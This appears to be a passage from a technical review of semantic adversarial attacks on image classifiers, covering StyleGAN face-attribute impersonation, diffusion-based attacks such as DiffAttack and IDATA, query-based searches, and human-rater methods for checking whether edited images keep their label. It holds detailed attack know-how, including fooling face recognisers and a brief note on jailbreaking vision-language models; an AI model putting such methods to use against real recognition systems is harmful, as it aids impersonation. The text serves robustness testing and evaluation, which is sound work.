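Jia, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Adv-Attribute*, edit several attributes at once with StyleGAN, a generator that produces detailed faces. In StyleGAN's latent space, each named attribute corresponds to a direction z_i. The attack adds some noise n_i to each direction it uses, and adds the results to the face's own latent code m:

x̂ = G(m + Σ_i (z_i + n_i))

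A small network for each attribute produces the noise. Each network takes as input the difference between the features a face recogniser extracts from the attacker's face and from the target's. At each step, the attack updates the network for whichever attribute would most increase the similarity to the target.

A separate loss keeps z_i + n_i short and close to the direction of z_i, which is meant to preserve the attribute's meaning. The loss still leaves room for other changes. Even when the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the part of the change perpendicular to z_i, which may alter unnamed traits, is almost half as long as the part along z_i.

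The attack also balances resemblance to the target against stealth. It chooses the weights for the two losses that make their combined gradient as short as possible. For example, if the gradients are (2, 0) for resemblance and (0, 1) for stealth, the best weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the combined gradient is (0.4, 0.8). A small step in the opposite direction reduces both losses at the same rate, so the larger gradient doesn't dominate. Jia and colleagues also set a minimum for each weight.

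The Adv-Attribute paper tested impersonation on 1,000 pairs of faces from each of two collections, using two recognisers to make the images and a third to test them. Its method succeeded for 31.8% to 50.2% of pairs, compared with 5.8% to 19.4% for SemanticAdv. The method's two new components made little difference, since removing the attribute selection lowered the success rate by at most 3.8 percentage points and holding the weights fixed lowered it by at most 1.6. Most of the gain over SemanticAdv must therefore come from the rest of the design, such as the use of StyleGAN or of several attributes.

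*Generating Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Patch via Attention-guided Adversarial Inpainting* (2023) reports lower rates for Adv-Attribute on partly different photographs. Nine of its twelve results are between 22.5% and 31.8%. The other three, at 84% to 86%, are probably for recognisers that the attack used to make the images. Since each paper reports that its own method is best, a tester should expect transfer rates nearer the lower range until an independent comparison exists.

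### Searching latent codes without names

An attacker can also search a generator's latent codes without starting from named attributes. In 2018 work cited by Joshi and colleagues, Zhao and others trained a network to find a latent code for an existing image, then searched nearby codes. In an ordinary generator, one number in the code may affect several traits, so it can be hard to tell which traits the search changed.

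Li, Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Transcending Adversarial Perturbations*, try to separate the traits first. The input to their generator has three parts. The first gives the label, such as the digit 7. The second consists of two numbers, which the generator learns to use for visible variation in shape. The third, with 100 or more numbers, covers everything else. The method doesn't specify what the two shape numbers should mean, so a person has to look at the images afterwards to name the change.

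During training, the generator first learns to reconstruct images and separate the three parts of the code, then learns to produce images that a victim network, MobileNet-V2, misclassifies. An attack starts from the image's reconstruction and tries shape values on the edges of a growing rectangle, in steps of 0.01, until the victim network's label changes. In one example, the search opened a gap in the lower left of a handwritten 0, and the network labelled it 7.

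Li and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and on photographs of defects in steel strip. The attack fooled MobileNet-V2 on 88.6% of the digits and 86.0% of the defects. Each transfer figure below is the percentage of all attacked images that fooled both MobileNet-V2 and the named network.

| Images | Also fooled ResNet-18 | Also fooled ResNeXt-50 | Best pixel attack with the same average ℓ2 change |
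|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.8% | 86.9% | 42.0% and 66.6% |
| Steel defects | 76.0% | 71.1% | 56.3% and 66.3% |

For digits, about 99% of the images that fooled MobileNet-V2 also fooled ResNet-18. Li and colleagues attribute the high transfer to images that stay close to real data. But transfer would also be high if the digit really had changed. A 0 with a wide enough gap is no longer clearly a 0, and the second stage of training rewards the generator for making such changes. Keeping the label part of the code fixed doesn't prevent this, because that part records the digit the generator was supposed to draw, which may not be the digit people see.

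## Editing images with diffusion models and text

The generators in the previous section mostly produce faces, which limits what an attacker can edit. A general-purpose diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, trained on a huge collection of captioned images, can edit almost any photograph. However, it takes longer to run and, in most designs, gives the attacker less control over what changes.

### From photograph to noisy code and back

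A diffusion model contains a network that predicts the noise in a partly noisy image. (Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder turns back into pixels.) DDIM, a common way of running such a model, involves no randomness. At each step it estimates the clean image and then puts back slightly less noise than before:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε) / √a_t

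x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − a_{t−1}) · ε

Here x_t is the code at noise level t and ε is the predicted noise. The number a_t is 1 for a clean image and falls towards 0 as the noise increases. DDIM inversion runs these steps backwards. It starts from the photograph and adds the noise the network predicts until it reaches a noisy code from which the model can rebuild the photograph.

For example, take an image with a single value of 1 and one step to a noise level where a_t is 0.64. If the network predicts noise of 0.5, the code is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. Denoising with the same prediction gives (1.1 − 0.3)/0.8 = 1. When denoising, however, the network makes its prediction from 1.1 instead of 1. If it predicts 0.6, the result is 0.925, a reconstruction error of 0.075. An attacker who raises the code to 1.2 gets an image value of 1.125 if the prediction stays at 0.5.

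A text prompt acts through the predicted noise. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the model exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε_none + w · (ε_prompt − ε_none)

With predictions of 0.5 and 0.7 and a weight w of 2.5, the model uses 1.0.

The number of inverted steps limits what an edit can change. Early denoising steps set an image's layout and later ones fill in the details, so an attacker who inverts only a few steps can alter surfaces and small features but not the layout.

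An attacker can change the noisy code, the text condition or the diffusion model's parameters, or use a mask to replace part of the code with part of another image's code.

### Semantic Transformation and Latent Masking

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, describe two attacks that need no attribute labels. The first, Semantic Transformation, adjusts the noisy code, the diffusion model's parameters or both to minimise:

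LPIPS(x, x′) − KL(F(x), F(x′))

LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing their features in a trained network. KL measures how far the classifier's output for the edited image x′ is from its output for the original x. The attack inverts the photograph over 40 steps but uses only 15 denoising steps while it searches. When the label changes, it regenerates the image with all 40 steps and checks that the classifier still gets it wrong.

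Latent Masking avoids the slow gradients through the diffusion model. It inverts two photographs, uses a map of the regions that matter most to the classifier as a mask m, and combines the codes:

new code = (1 − m) · source code + m · target code

The mask grows until the label changes. Wang and colleagues describe its threshold δ as the percentage of the map to keep, but they start δ at 100 and lower it. Under that description, the first try would copy the whole target image. The method makes sense only if δ is a percentile, so that δ = 90 keeps the top 10%.

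They tested both attacks against a ResNet-18 that recognises 307 people, using 500 CelebA-HQ faces. The table also shows Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images. A lower FID is better, and unaltered faces scored 30.7.

| Attack | Success rate | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues' attribute attack, age only | 71.8% | 48.9 | 50 |
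| Semantic Transformation, white-box | 99.2–100% | 36.6–37.9 | 31–37 |
| Semantic Transformation, black-box, code only | 59.2% | 115.0 | 206 |
| Semantic Transformation, black-box, model or both | 100% | 94.4–96.9 | 65–67 |
| Latent Masking | 98.8–99.8% | 64.4–67.1 | 19–27 |

The black-box version takes its gradients from an Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet, but it also checks the victim model's label after editing and continues until the label changes. Its 100% success rate is therefore not a transfer rate in the usual sense, and the high FID suggests that many faces were badly distorted by the time the label changed. JPEG compression, which caused no errors on the unaltered faces, restored the correct label for 32.8% of the black-box images.

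On a second task, classifying faces as male or female, the white-box attack succeeded on at most 78.2% of images and the black-box attack on up to 97.4%, so the white-box search must have missed some of the classifier's errors. But the black-box images had an FID above 220, so some may no longer have shown a recognisable face.

Latent Masking may also change the correct label, as moving facial landmarks can. It masks the features the classifier uses to identify a person, such as the eyes and nose, and replaces them with someone else's.

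### DiffAttack and its attention maps

DiffAttack, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced, is meant to fool classifiers the attacker has never used. It inverts only the last 5 of 20 steps and then adjusts the code 30 times to minimise:

10 · L_attack + 10,000 · L_transfer + 100 · L_structure

L_attack falls as a substitute classifier's loss on the correct label rises. The other two terms use the diffusion model's attention maps.

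A cross-attention map records how strongly each position in the image responds to a word in the prompt, here the name of the correct class. L_transfer is the variance of this map. For example, the variance is 0.0675 when four positions have values of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0 when all four have 0.25. Minimising L_transfer spreads the diffusion model's attention away from the object, so the attack has to mislead the diffusion model as well as the substitute classifier.

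A self-attention map records how strongly positions in the image relate to each other, which captures the layout of objects. L_structure penalises differences between the edited image's self-attention maps and those of an unedited copy.

Chen and colleagues tested DiffAttack on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, using six substitute classifiers in turn. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, its own accuracy fell from 92.7% to 3.7%, and the average accuracy of ten other models fell to 39.2%. The best pixel attack reduced that average to 40.9%, but its images had an FID of 79.8, compared with 62.6 for DiffAttack and 57.8 for unaltered images. DiffAttack transferred best from four of the six substitutes, while pixel attacks did better from Inception-v3 and slightly better from ConvNeXt.

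The attention maps contributed less than their role in the design suggests. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, adding the prompt reduced the other models' average accuracy from 70.0% to 66.5%, and adding L_transfer reduced it only to 65.4%. Inverting 5 steps instead of 10 accounted for most of the drop in FID, lowering it from 97.9 to 66.7. The self-attention loss and a more careful reconstruction together lowered it by another 4.4 points.

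DiffAttack has little success when the attacker needs an unseen model to give one chosen wrong label.

### Searching among natural images

In *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, Chen and colleagues (a different group) start from the idea that natural photographs occupy a small, smooth region, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. Most random grids of pixels look like static, while a good generative model produces almost nothing but plausible pictures. Their method, Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), finds the photograph's latent code z and moves it in a direction δ that raises the classifier's loss:

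maximise J(F(G(z + δ)), y) over δ

G is the diffusion model, F is the classifier and y is the correct label. The search can change colour, texture and shape together because the attacker doesn't choose a type of change in advance.

The edited image should look natural, but its subject may change, since the search can move from a husky towards a wolf. *SCA* (2024) addresses this with an inversion method designed to preserve the photograph's content and with semantic guidance during the search.

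### Edits that follow an instruction

Text can let us describe the change in words again. LANCE, a 2023 method for testing classifiers, uses a language model to change one detail in a photograph's caption, such as "a dog on grass" to "a dog on snow". A diffusion model then edits the photograph to match. LANCE doesn't search for weaknesses in a particular classifier, so its edits serve the same purpose as the random edits in the four measurements described earlier. Instruct2Attack, also from 2023, follows a written instruction such as "make it snow", but uses the classifier's gradients to find a latent code that causes an error.

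The optimised code may contain changes beyond the one requested in the instruction, as with feature blending in SemanticAdv. A tester can check this by following the same instruction without optimisation. For example, if adding snow this way doesn't cause the error, the failure can't be attributed to snow.

Attackers can also change the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents its words inside the model. The evidence so far suggests that this works less well than changing the noisy code. In tests for DiffAttack, images made this way transferred poorly. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper on score-based attacks, a search over the embedding alone reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 92.7% to 67.9% and the vision transformer ViT-B's from 93.7% to 76.7%. A search over the code alone, with a similar number of queries, reduced them to 20.8% and 24.0%. The altered embedding also no longer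 corresponds to any particular words, so the attack loses the main advantage of using text.

### Invertible diffusion and transfer

To calculate how the noisy code affects the classifier's output, a computer normally stores the intermediate values of every denoising step. Memory use therefore grows with the number of steps, which is one reason attacks such as DiffAttack use so few. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes each step exactly reversible, so the computer can recalculate the intermediate values instead of storing them.

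They run two copies of the code, x and y. The model denoises each copy using noise predicted from the other, then mixes them:

new x = p · x + (1 − p) · y

new y = p · y + (1 − p) · new x

With p = 0.5, x = 1 and y = 2, the new values are 1.5 and 1.75. Going backwards, y = (1.75 − 0.5 × 1.5)/0.5 = 2, and then x = (1.5 − 0.5 × 2)/0.5 = 1. Inversion can also recover the predicted noise exactly, because the copy it was computed from is available in both directions. This avoids the mismatch that causes reconstruction errors in ordinary DDIM inversion.

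The attack inverts 20 of 50 steps and runs 20 rounds of optimisation. It changes only the coarse part of the code, and its loss includes LPIPS to keep the image close to the original. The reversible design reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes and barely changed the success rate (67.3% compared with 67.1%).

In Pan and colleagues' test, restricting the attack to coarse changes reduced the average success rate from 67.1% to 64.4% without the reversible design and from 67.3% to 65.0% with it. This contradicts their claim that the restriction improves transfer. The restriction also brought the images closer to the originals, so it might still help when attacks have to stay within the same LPIPS limit.

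The next table shows their comparison with ResNet-50 as the substitute. They call the percentages success rates, but the figures count every wrong label, including those the models already gave to unaltered images.

| Attack | Errors by ResNet-50 | Average errors by ten other models | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 11.0% | 57.8 | – |
| DiffAttack | 96.8% | 60.9% | 62.6 | 0.137 |
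| ACA | 88.0% | 60.5% | 76.6 | 0.378 |
| IDATA | 97.7% | 62.7% | 59.8 | 0.133 |

IDATA transferred best from all four substitute models, but it beat the next-best diffusion attack by less than two percentage points each time. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, the printed average of 43.0% includes the result on Inception-v3 itself. Without that result, the average is 37.6% and the lead over ACA is less than one point. So IDATA's clearest advantages are its lower memory use and better image quality.

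Pan and colleagues also tested IDATA on photographs of birds and cars, where it caused average error rates of 70% to 86% on unseen classifiers. The labels in both collections depend on fine distinctions between species of bird or models of car, so some of the edits may have changed the correct label.

### Fooling the classifier while keeping the picture

Every attack in this section has to balance two aims. Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper describes a way, due to Zhang and others, to write this as a product of two probabilities:

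p_adv(x) ∝ p_victim(x) · p_distance(x)

The first factor is high for images that the victim gives the wrong label, and the second is high for images close to the original. Three invented candidates show how the product works:

| Candidate | p_victim | p_distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| Moderately edited | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| A different object | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0095 |

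The moderately edited image wins because it does fairly well on both counts. But the distance factor is only a stand-in for people's judgement.

Jiang and colleagues (2025) treat the problem as preference alignment, which means adjusting a generative model towards what someone wants from it. Developers usually use it to make pictures that people like. An adversary wants an image that stays faithful to the photograph but also fools the classifier. These preferences conflict, and optimising a model for both at once can raise the attack score by damaging the image. The paper's method, Adversary Preferences Alignment (APA), separates the two by first fine-tuning the diffusion model to reproduce the photograph faithfully, then changing the code or the prompt embedding to fool a substitute classifier.

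Separating the stages doesn't remove the conflict. In the 2026 comparison, one version of APA reduced the victim models' average accuracy to 28.0% with an FID of 65.2. A stronger version reduced it to 17.7%, but its FID of 72.0 was the worst of the unrestricted attacks tested.

### Querying the victim during denoising

The 2026 score-based attack doesn't need a substitute classifier. Like DiffAttack, it inverts 5 of Stable Diffusion's 20 steps. It then searches for a better code six times, once before denoising and once after each of the five steps. Each search uses up to 60 or 120 queries, so the attack uses at most 360 or 720 per image.

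The most effective version estimates the gradient by nudging all the numbers in the code in a random direction u:

g = average of [S(x + ηu) − S(x)]/η · u

S is the logarithm of the probability that the victim classifier assigns to its most likely wrong label. If a step of size η = 0.1 raises S from −3.0 to −2.9, the slope in that direction is 1. The attack averages over many directions, then moves every number in the code up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of g.

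The table compares this with attacks that rely on transfer. Accuracies are averages over eleven ImageNet classifiers.

| Attack | Queries per image | Remaining accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| DiffAttack | 0 | 39.4% | 65.4 |
| ACA | 0 | 38.6% | 64.8 |
| APA, stronger version | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Search over the code | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| Search over the code | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
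| The same, with runner-up guidance | up to 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |
| Search over code and prompt embedding | up to 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 |

(ACA's FID is much better here than in Pan and colleagues' tests, where it ranged from 76.6 to 85.3, so its image quality remains uncertain.)

Runner-up guidance steers the denoising towards the victim classifier's most likely wrong label. This halves the remaining accuracy but can add visible features of the wrong class, so some of the extra successes may be images that have actually changed class. Searching over the prompt embedding reduces image quality less, but for this version of the attack, using all the queries on the code worked better.

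The search method matters as much as the number of queries. A method that changes one number in the code at a time left the classifier with 70.8% accuracy after 720 queries.

The 2026 paper also helps separate the effect of the search from that of the editor. With runner-up guidance but no search over the code, ResNet-50 kept 85.2% accuracy and ViT-B 88.8%. Those runs include any reconstruction errors, so reconstruction probably caused only a small part of the attack's effect on accuracy.

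Latent-HSJA, the GAN-based method in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022), needs only the label that the victim classifier predicts. It starts from the latent code of an image that the classifier already gives the wrong label, then moves that code towards the code of the original photograph while checking that the label stays wrong.

Chen and colleagues adapted Latent-HSJA to their diffusion model and ran it on ResNet-50. The attack reduced accuracy to 37.9% after 360 queries, but accuracy was higher, at 45.2%, after 7,200. The extra queries bring the image closer to the original, so it ends up just across the boundary between two labels. Saving an image rounds its pixel values to whole numbers from 0 to 255, which returns many of these images to the correct label. A tester should therefore save and reload each image before counting it as an error.

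Training classifiers against pixel changes gave them little protection from the query-based attack. On four classifiers trained this way, searching over the code with 720 queries reduced average accuracy from 83.2% to 9.6%. The best transfer attack reduced it to 16.5%.

### Time and the models tested

Diffusion attacks remain slow. Wang and colleagues report times for faces of 256 × 256 pixels on an Nvidia A40 processor. At 30 seconds per image, a test on 1,000 photographs takes just over eight hours. The same test on an online service would need 720,000 queries, at 720 per image.

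The main comparisons use the same eleven ImageNet classifiers: five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. The newest design, ConvNeXt, dates from 2022. None is a vision-language model, so the success rates above don't show how well the attacks would work against CLIP or a current chat model.

Alotaibi and Ahmed list ten papers that combine diffusion with attacks on vision-language models, but they describe this work as jailbreaking, in which the attacker tries to get a model to produce content it should refuse. A successful jailbreak is weak evidence of whether the model would mislabel an edited photograph. The score-based attack could be run on CLIP, which gives a score for each class. Attacking a chat model that returns only text would usually require a label-only attack or a transfer attack.

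## Checking that the altered images keep their label and look natural

Most attack papers count any change in the classifier's prediction as a success, and few check with people whether the picture still shows the same thing. Studies with human raters usually test whether an image looks real or edited, which doesn't show whether its label is still correct.

### Label, realism and visible editing

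A tester can ask whether people still give an altered image its original label, whether it looks like a real photograph on its own, and whether it looks unedited next to the original. The table lists the likely answers for five invented images.

| Altered image | Keeps its label | Looks real on its own | Looks unedited next to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car repainted a plausible blue | Yes | Yes | No |
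| Green frog turned purple | Yes | No | No |
| Husky redrawn as a convincing wolf | No | Yes | No |
| Small red traffic light turned green in a wide street scene | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Photograph with odd indoor lighting, barely altered | Yes | No | Yes |

Every test needs a check that the altered image keeps its label, because otherwise a prediction counted as an error may be correct. Realism matters when the attacker has to get past a human reviewer. The comparison with the original matters only if someone, such as an investigator, has the original.

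An image can also stop belonging to any class in the task. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, show three images that a digit classifier got wrong. Only one, which is still the intended 9, is a fair test of the classifier. Another has become a different digit, and the third is no longer a digit.

### Asking people for the label

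Raters should see the altered image alone, because the original would suggest the answer. They should also choose from a list of plausible answers. For an ImageNet photograph, the list could include the original label, the classifier's wrong label, a few similar classes, "something else" and "can't tell". Raters can look for as long as they like, because the aim is to find out what the picture shows, not whether it misleads at a glance.

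The 2018 contest by Brown and colleagues has unusually strict rules. At least three people judge each image, answering "definitely yes", "definitely no" or one of two unsure options for both "bird" and "bicycle". An image counts only if everyone answers "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object must also fill at least half the image, be complete and unobstructed, and not be a toy or a painting. A defender who finds an accepted image ambiguous can appeal to a review board.

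Requiring raters to agree unanimously suits a contest in which one image can defeat a defence, but it is less suitable for estimating a success rate, because one careless rater can reject a good image. The table shows how often an image would pass under different rules if raters judged independently.

| Chance that one rater keeps the label | All of three agree | All of five agree | At least three of five agree |
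|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 32.8% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 7.8% | 68.3% |

Adding raters makes a unanimity rule stricter, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing both the rule and the number of raters. Five raters per image is a reasonable choice because the tester can then report results under both a majority rule and a unanimity rule.

The tester should also report how often raters agreed. *Defuse* (2021) had annotators label unrestricted adversarial examples and measured the share who chose the most popular label. Agreement was generally high, but slightly lower for images from regions of the latent space where the classifier made errors. This suggests that an attack tends to find more ambiguous images, so the label check should cover the images that fooled the classifier. A check on all edited images would overstate how often the successful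 ones keep their label.

Those images should be mixed with three kinds of control:

- unaltered originals, which show how often raters reject a correct label;
- reconstructions without an edit, which show whether the editor alone makes objects hard to recognise;
- clear pictures of other classes, which expose raters who accept whatever label they expect.

### Choosing the more realistic image

Bhattad and colleagues tested the realism of their colour attack cAdv and their texture attack tAdv on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers saw an altered and an unaltered image for three seconds, then had up to five minutes to pick the realistic one. For each attack, the researchers made 600 pairs from 200 altered images and their originals, and at least ten workers judged each pair. They excluded workers who finished in under 30 seconds. 598 workers completed at least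 one round.

The table shows how often workers picked the altered image. A score of 50% means that they couldn't tell the difference.

| Attack | Altered image picked |
|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner pixel attack | 49.7% |
| cAdv, colour hints from all eight clusters | 47.6% |
| cAdv, hints from four clusters | 47.3% |
| cAdv, hints from one cluster | 42.7% |
| tAdv, standard version | 43.3% |
| tAdv, most texture and three rounds | 40.6% |

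If workers recognise the altered image in a share d of trials and guess in the rest, they pick it (1 − d)/2 of the time. A score of 47.6% then means they recognised it in 4.8% of trials, and a score of 43.3% means they did so in 13.4%. The average could hide a few obvious failures among many convincing images, so a tester should also check the scores for individual images.

If all choices were independent, the sampling error with at least 6,000 choices per attack would be about 1.3 percentage points either way, and the best cAdv score would be slightly but measurably below 50%. The true margin is wider because many choices came from the same worker or involved the same image.

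The study gives little evidence about how an altered image looks next to its own original. Two hundred altered images can form only 200 pairs with their own originals, so at least 400 of the 600 pairs must have combined different photographs.

It also doesn't test whether the images keep their label, because no worker had to say what either image showed. An attack that turned every husky into a perfectly realistic wolf could score 50% even though every label was wrong.

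### Rating images one at a time

Fazlija and colleagues retested six published attacks by making new images with them, and people found the edits much easier to spot. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real photographs and 50 images altered by one attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). The images appeared one at a time in random order.

Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test. Colour-blind raters would probably overestimate how well a colour attack hides its changes, according to *How Real Is Real?* (2024), which describes a prototype of the study. Participants then had to identify the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. The study also had six attention checks, which included badly damaged images and pictures with written instructions to choose a particular answer. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 remained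 after all the checks and dropouts.

| Attack | Success rate | Average rating of altered images | Average rating of real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Global hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
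| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 92.2% | −1.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

To test whether an attack is imperceptible, Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which requires the 90% confidence interval for the gap between the ratings to lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2 points. Finding no significant difference would not be enough, because a study with few participants might miss a large one. For example, a small study might find a gap of 0.1 with an interval from −0.3 to 0.5, which would establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

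None of the six attacks came close to passing. In a seventh study, an attack designed to transfer between models had a gap of about 1.0, but it fooled the classifier on only 3.6% of images.

The 0.2 margin comes from simulations of how much the average rating of real images varies between groups of 50 participants, so it reflects noise in the ratings, not the smallest difference a viewer would care about. The gaps are so large that a somewhat wider margin wouldn't change the result.

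Differences between the experiments may explain why the cAdv result seems to contradict the earlier score of 47.3%, which came from the same number of clusters and hints. Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained classifier, which may have forced cAdv to make larger colour changes. They also taught participants to treat unusual colours as signs of editing, and participants spent about six seconds on each image, compared with three seconds on each pair in the earlier test. A realism score therefore applies to a particular combination of attack, classifier and question.

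Ratings also depend on the other images in the study. Real photographs scored 0.9 to 1.0 alongside the more obvious attacks but only 0.6 alongside AdvPP, probably because participants became less sure of what was real. Each study therefore needs its own real photographs as controls.

Participants didn't label the images, so the success rates may include edits that changed the correct label. The risk seems greatest for ACA, whose outputs Fazlija and colleagues describe as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

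### Automatic substitutes

Automatic scores can screen thousands of images, but each can mislead.

| Method | What it measures | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Difference between the network features of an image and its original | A repainted car scores badly, while a small traffic light that turns green scores well |
| FID | Difference between the feature statistics of two sets of images | Individual images can change class without changing the statistics |
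| No-reference quality score | Blur, noise and similar flaws in one image | A sharp picture of the wrong animal scores well, and a genuine grainy photograph badly |
| Vision-language model as judge | Whatever the prompt asks about one image | It may miss subtle edits or make the same mistake as the classifier |

For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each set, FID reduces to:

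(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

If an editor turned every dog in a collection into a cat and every cat into a dog, the means and spreads could stay the same. FID would then be close to zero even though every label would be wrong.

Fazlija and colleagues compared people's ratings with several automatic scores, including a Fréchet distance calculated like FID but with features from a newer network. They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to rate each image on the same scale as the participants. The attacks below are ordered from the smallest gap in people's ratings to the largest. The approximate number of images can be inferred from the success rates.

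| Attack | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Successful images | Share GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1,865 | 240 | 29% |
| ACA | 793 | 1,270 | 61% |
| Global hue and saturation shift | 1,329 | 420 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | 696 | 1,340 | 89% |
| cAdv | 548 | 910 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | 147 | 2,730 | 95% |

The Fréchet distance ranks the attacks almost in reverse. Fazlija and colleagues take this as evidence that such scores don't match human perception, but differences in the number of images may explain much of it. Fréchet distances tend to be too high for small samples, and AdvPP had less than a tenth as many images as Natural Color Fool. A fair comparison would use the same number of images, made from the same photographs, for every attack.

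Scores for individual images avoid that problem but did little better. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 measures that compare an image with its original, including LPIPS. For each attack, the best measure's rank correlation with people's ratings was only 0.10 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement.

GPT-4o rated 96% of the real photographs as real. Using it to judge nearly 3,000 images would cost about $5, compared with $293 for a study with people. But it missed most of AdvPP's edits, which were also the hardest for people to spot. Newer models may do better, and a tester can check one by running it on the published SCOOTER images and comparing its answers with people's ratings.

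Some automatic validators check whether an image belongs to the task. They use a network trained to compress and rebuild the training images, and they reject any image that the network rebuilds badly. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compared two such validators with 220 human assessors. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and matched human judgements with 78% accuracy. However, the accepted images didn't always keep their original label, because a 9 that has been changed into a well-drawn 4 still belongs to the task.

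### When the right label is disputed

Some class names include a colour, such as ImageNet's "green lizard". Fazlija and colleagues use a photograph from this class to illustrate all six attacks. If an attack turns the lizard red, someone who knows the species may keep the label, while someone who goes by the name may reject it. The tester has to decide before the study whether the label means a species or an appearance. If colour defines the class, the simplest solution is to leave that class out of colour attacks.

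Gender labels raise a similar problem. In a collection such as CelebA, "male" and "female" record how a face looked to an annotator. An edit can change that judgement, so the right label for an edited face is the one raters give it after the edit. If the label is meant to record how the person identifies, an edit can't change it, but neither raters nor a classifier can determine it from a photograph alone.

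After an age edit, raters can check identity as they do after a landmark shift, by comparing the edited face with another photograph of the same person. The controls should include pairs of different people who look alike and pairs of genuine photographs of the same person taken many years apart, since people may fail to match those too. If raters match the edited faces much less often than genuine photographs with a similar age gap, the edit has probably changed more than age.

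### Correcting the success rate

The label check can be used to correct the attack success rate. In the invented example from earlier, the classifier labelled 930 images correctly and the optimised attack flipped 700 of them, an apparent success rate of 75.3%. Suppose the tester draws a random sample of 200 flipped images and raters keep the original label on 170, or 85%. The corrected rate is:

(700 / 930) × (170 / 200) = 0.64

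About 595 of the 700 flips are therefore real errors. The sample adds uncertainty, which the Wilson interval for a proportion estimates:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.85, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval for the share of flipped images that kept their label runs from 79.4% to 89.3%. Multiplying both ends by 700/930 gives a corrected success rate of about 60% to 67%. This range accounts for the uncertainty from checking only 200 of the 700 flipped images, but not for uncertainty from the choice of the original 1,000 images or from rater mistakes.

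The unaltered controls help estimate those mistakes. If raters kept the label on only 96% of unaltered images, some of the 30 rejected edits were probably fine. Dividing 85% by 96% gives 88.5%, which raises the corrected success rate to 66.6%. This assumes raters reject correct labels equally often on altered and unaltered images, and never accept a label that has become wrong.

The images that lost their label stay in the denominator and count as failed attacks. For some of them, a different edit might have fooled the classifier without changing the label, but the attack stopped at the first misclassification. The corrected rate may therefore underestimate what a more careful attacker could do. The tester can check this by excluding the rejected edits and continuing the search on those images.

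Random edits need a separate sample, because they may change the label more or less often than optimised ones. If raters kept the label on 95% of the 300 images flipped by random edits, the success rate of random edits would fall only from 32.3% to 30.6%. Correcting only the optimised attack's success rate would understate the gap between the two.

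## Working out what a classifier relied on

If a classifier labels a car "tench", a kind of fish, after an attacker turns the road blue, the cause of the error is still unclear. The classifier may treat blue as a sign of water, and so of fish. The training data may have contained no blue roads, so training didn't determine how the classifier should respond to one. Or the recolouring may have left faint patterns in the pixels that changed the label, with the blue itself contributing little. A tester can partly separate these explanations by altering the image further and checking whether the error persists.

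### What each explanation predicts

A shortcut is a feature that often accompanies a class in the training photographs without defining it, such as the grass around golf carts. If a classifier uses green as a shortcut, adding green to an image should push its prediction towards golf carts and other classes often photographed on grass, whether or not an optimiser chose the shade. Someone who knew the training data could often predict from the edit which wrong label the classifier would give.

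A different explanation is that the edited images are rare. Training mainly determines a classifier's answers near the training images. An edit may move a photograph off the manifold of natural images, so that it looks unlike any real one, or into a part of the manifold with few images, such as purple frogs. If rarity causes the errors, they should become more common as images become more unusual, and the wrong label should depend little on which unusual colour the attacker added.

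If the error comes mainly from fine pixel patterns introduced along with the visible edit, light blurring should remove it. Random edits, or the same visible edit made with other software, should rarely cause it. This explanation is more plausible for an attack that can adjust thousands of numbers, such as SemanticAdv, than for a hue and saturation shift.

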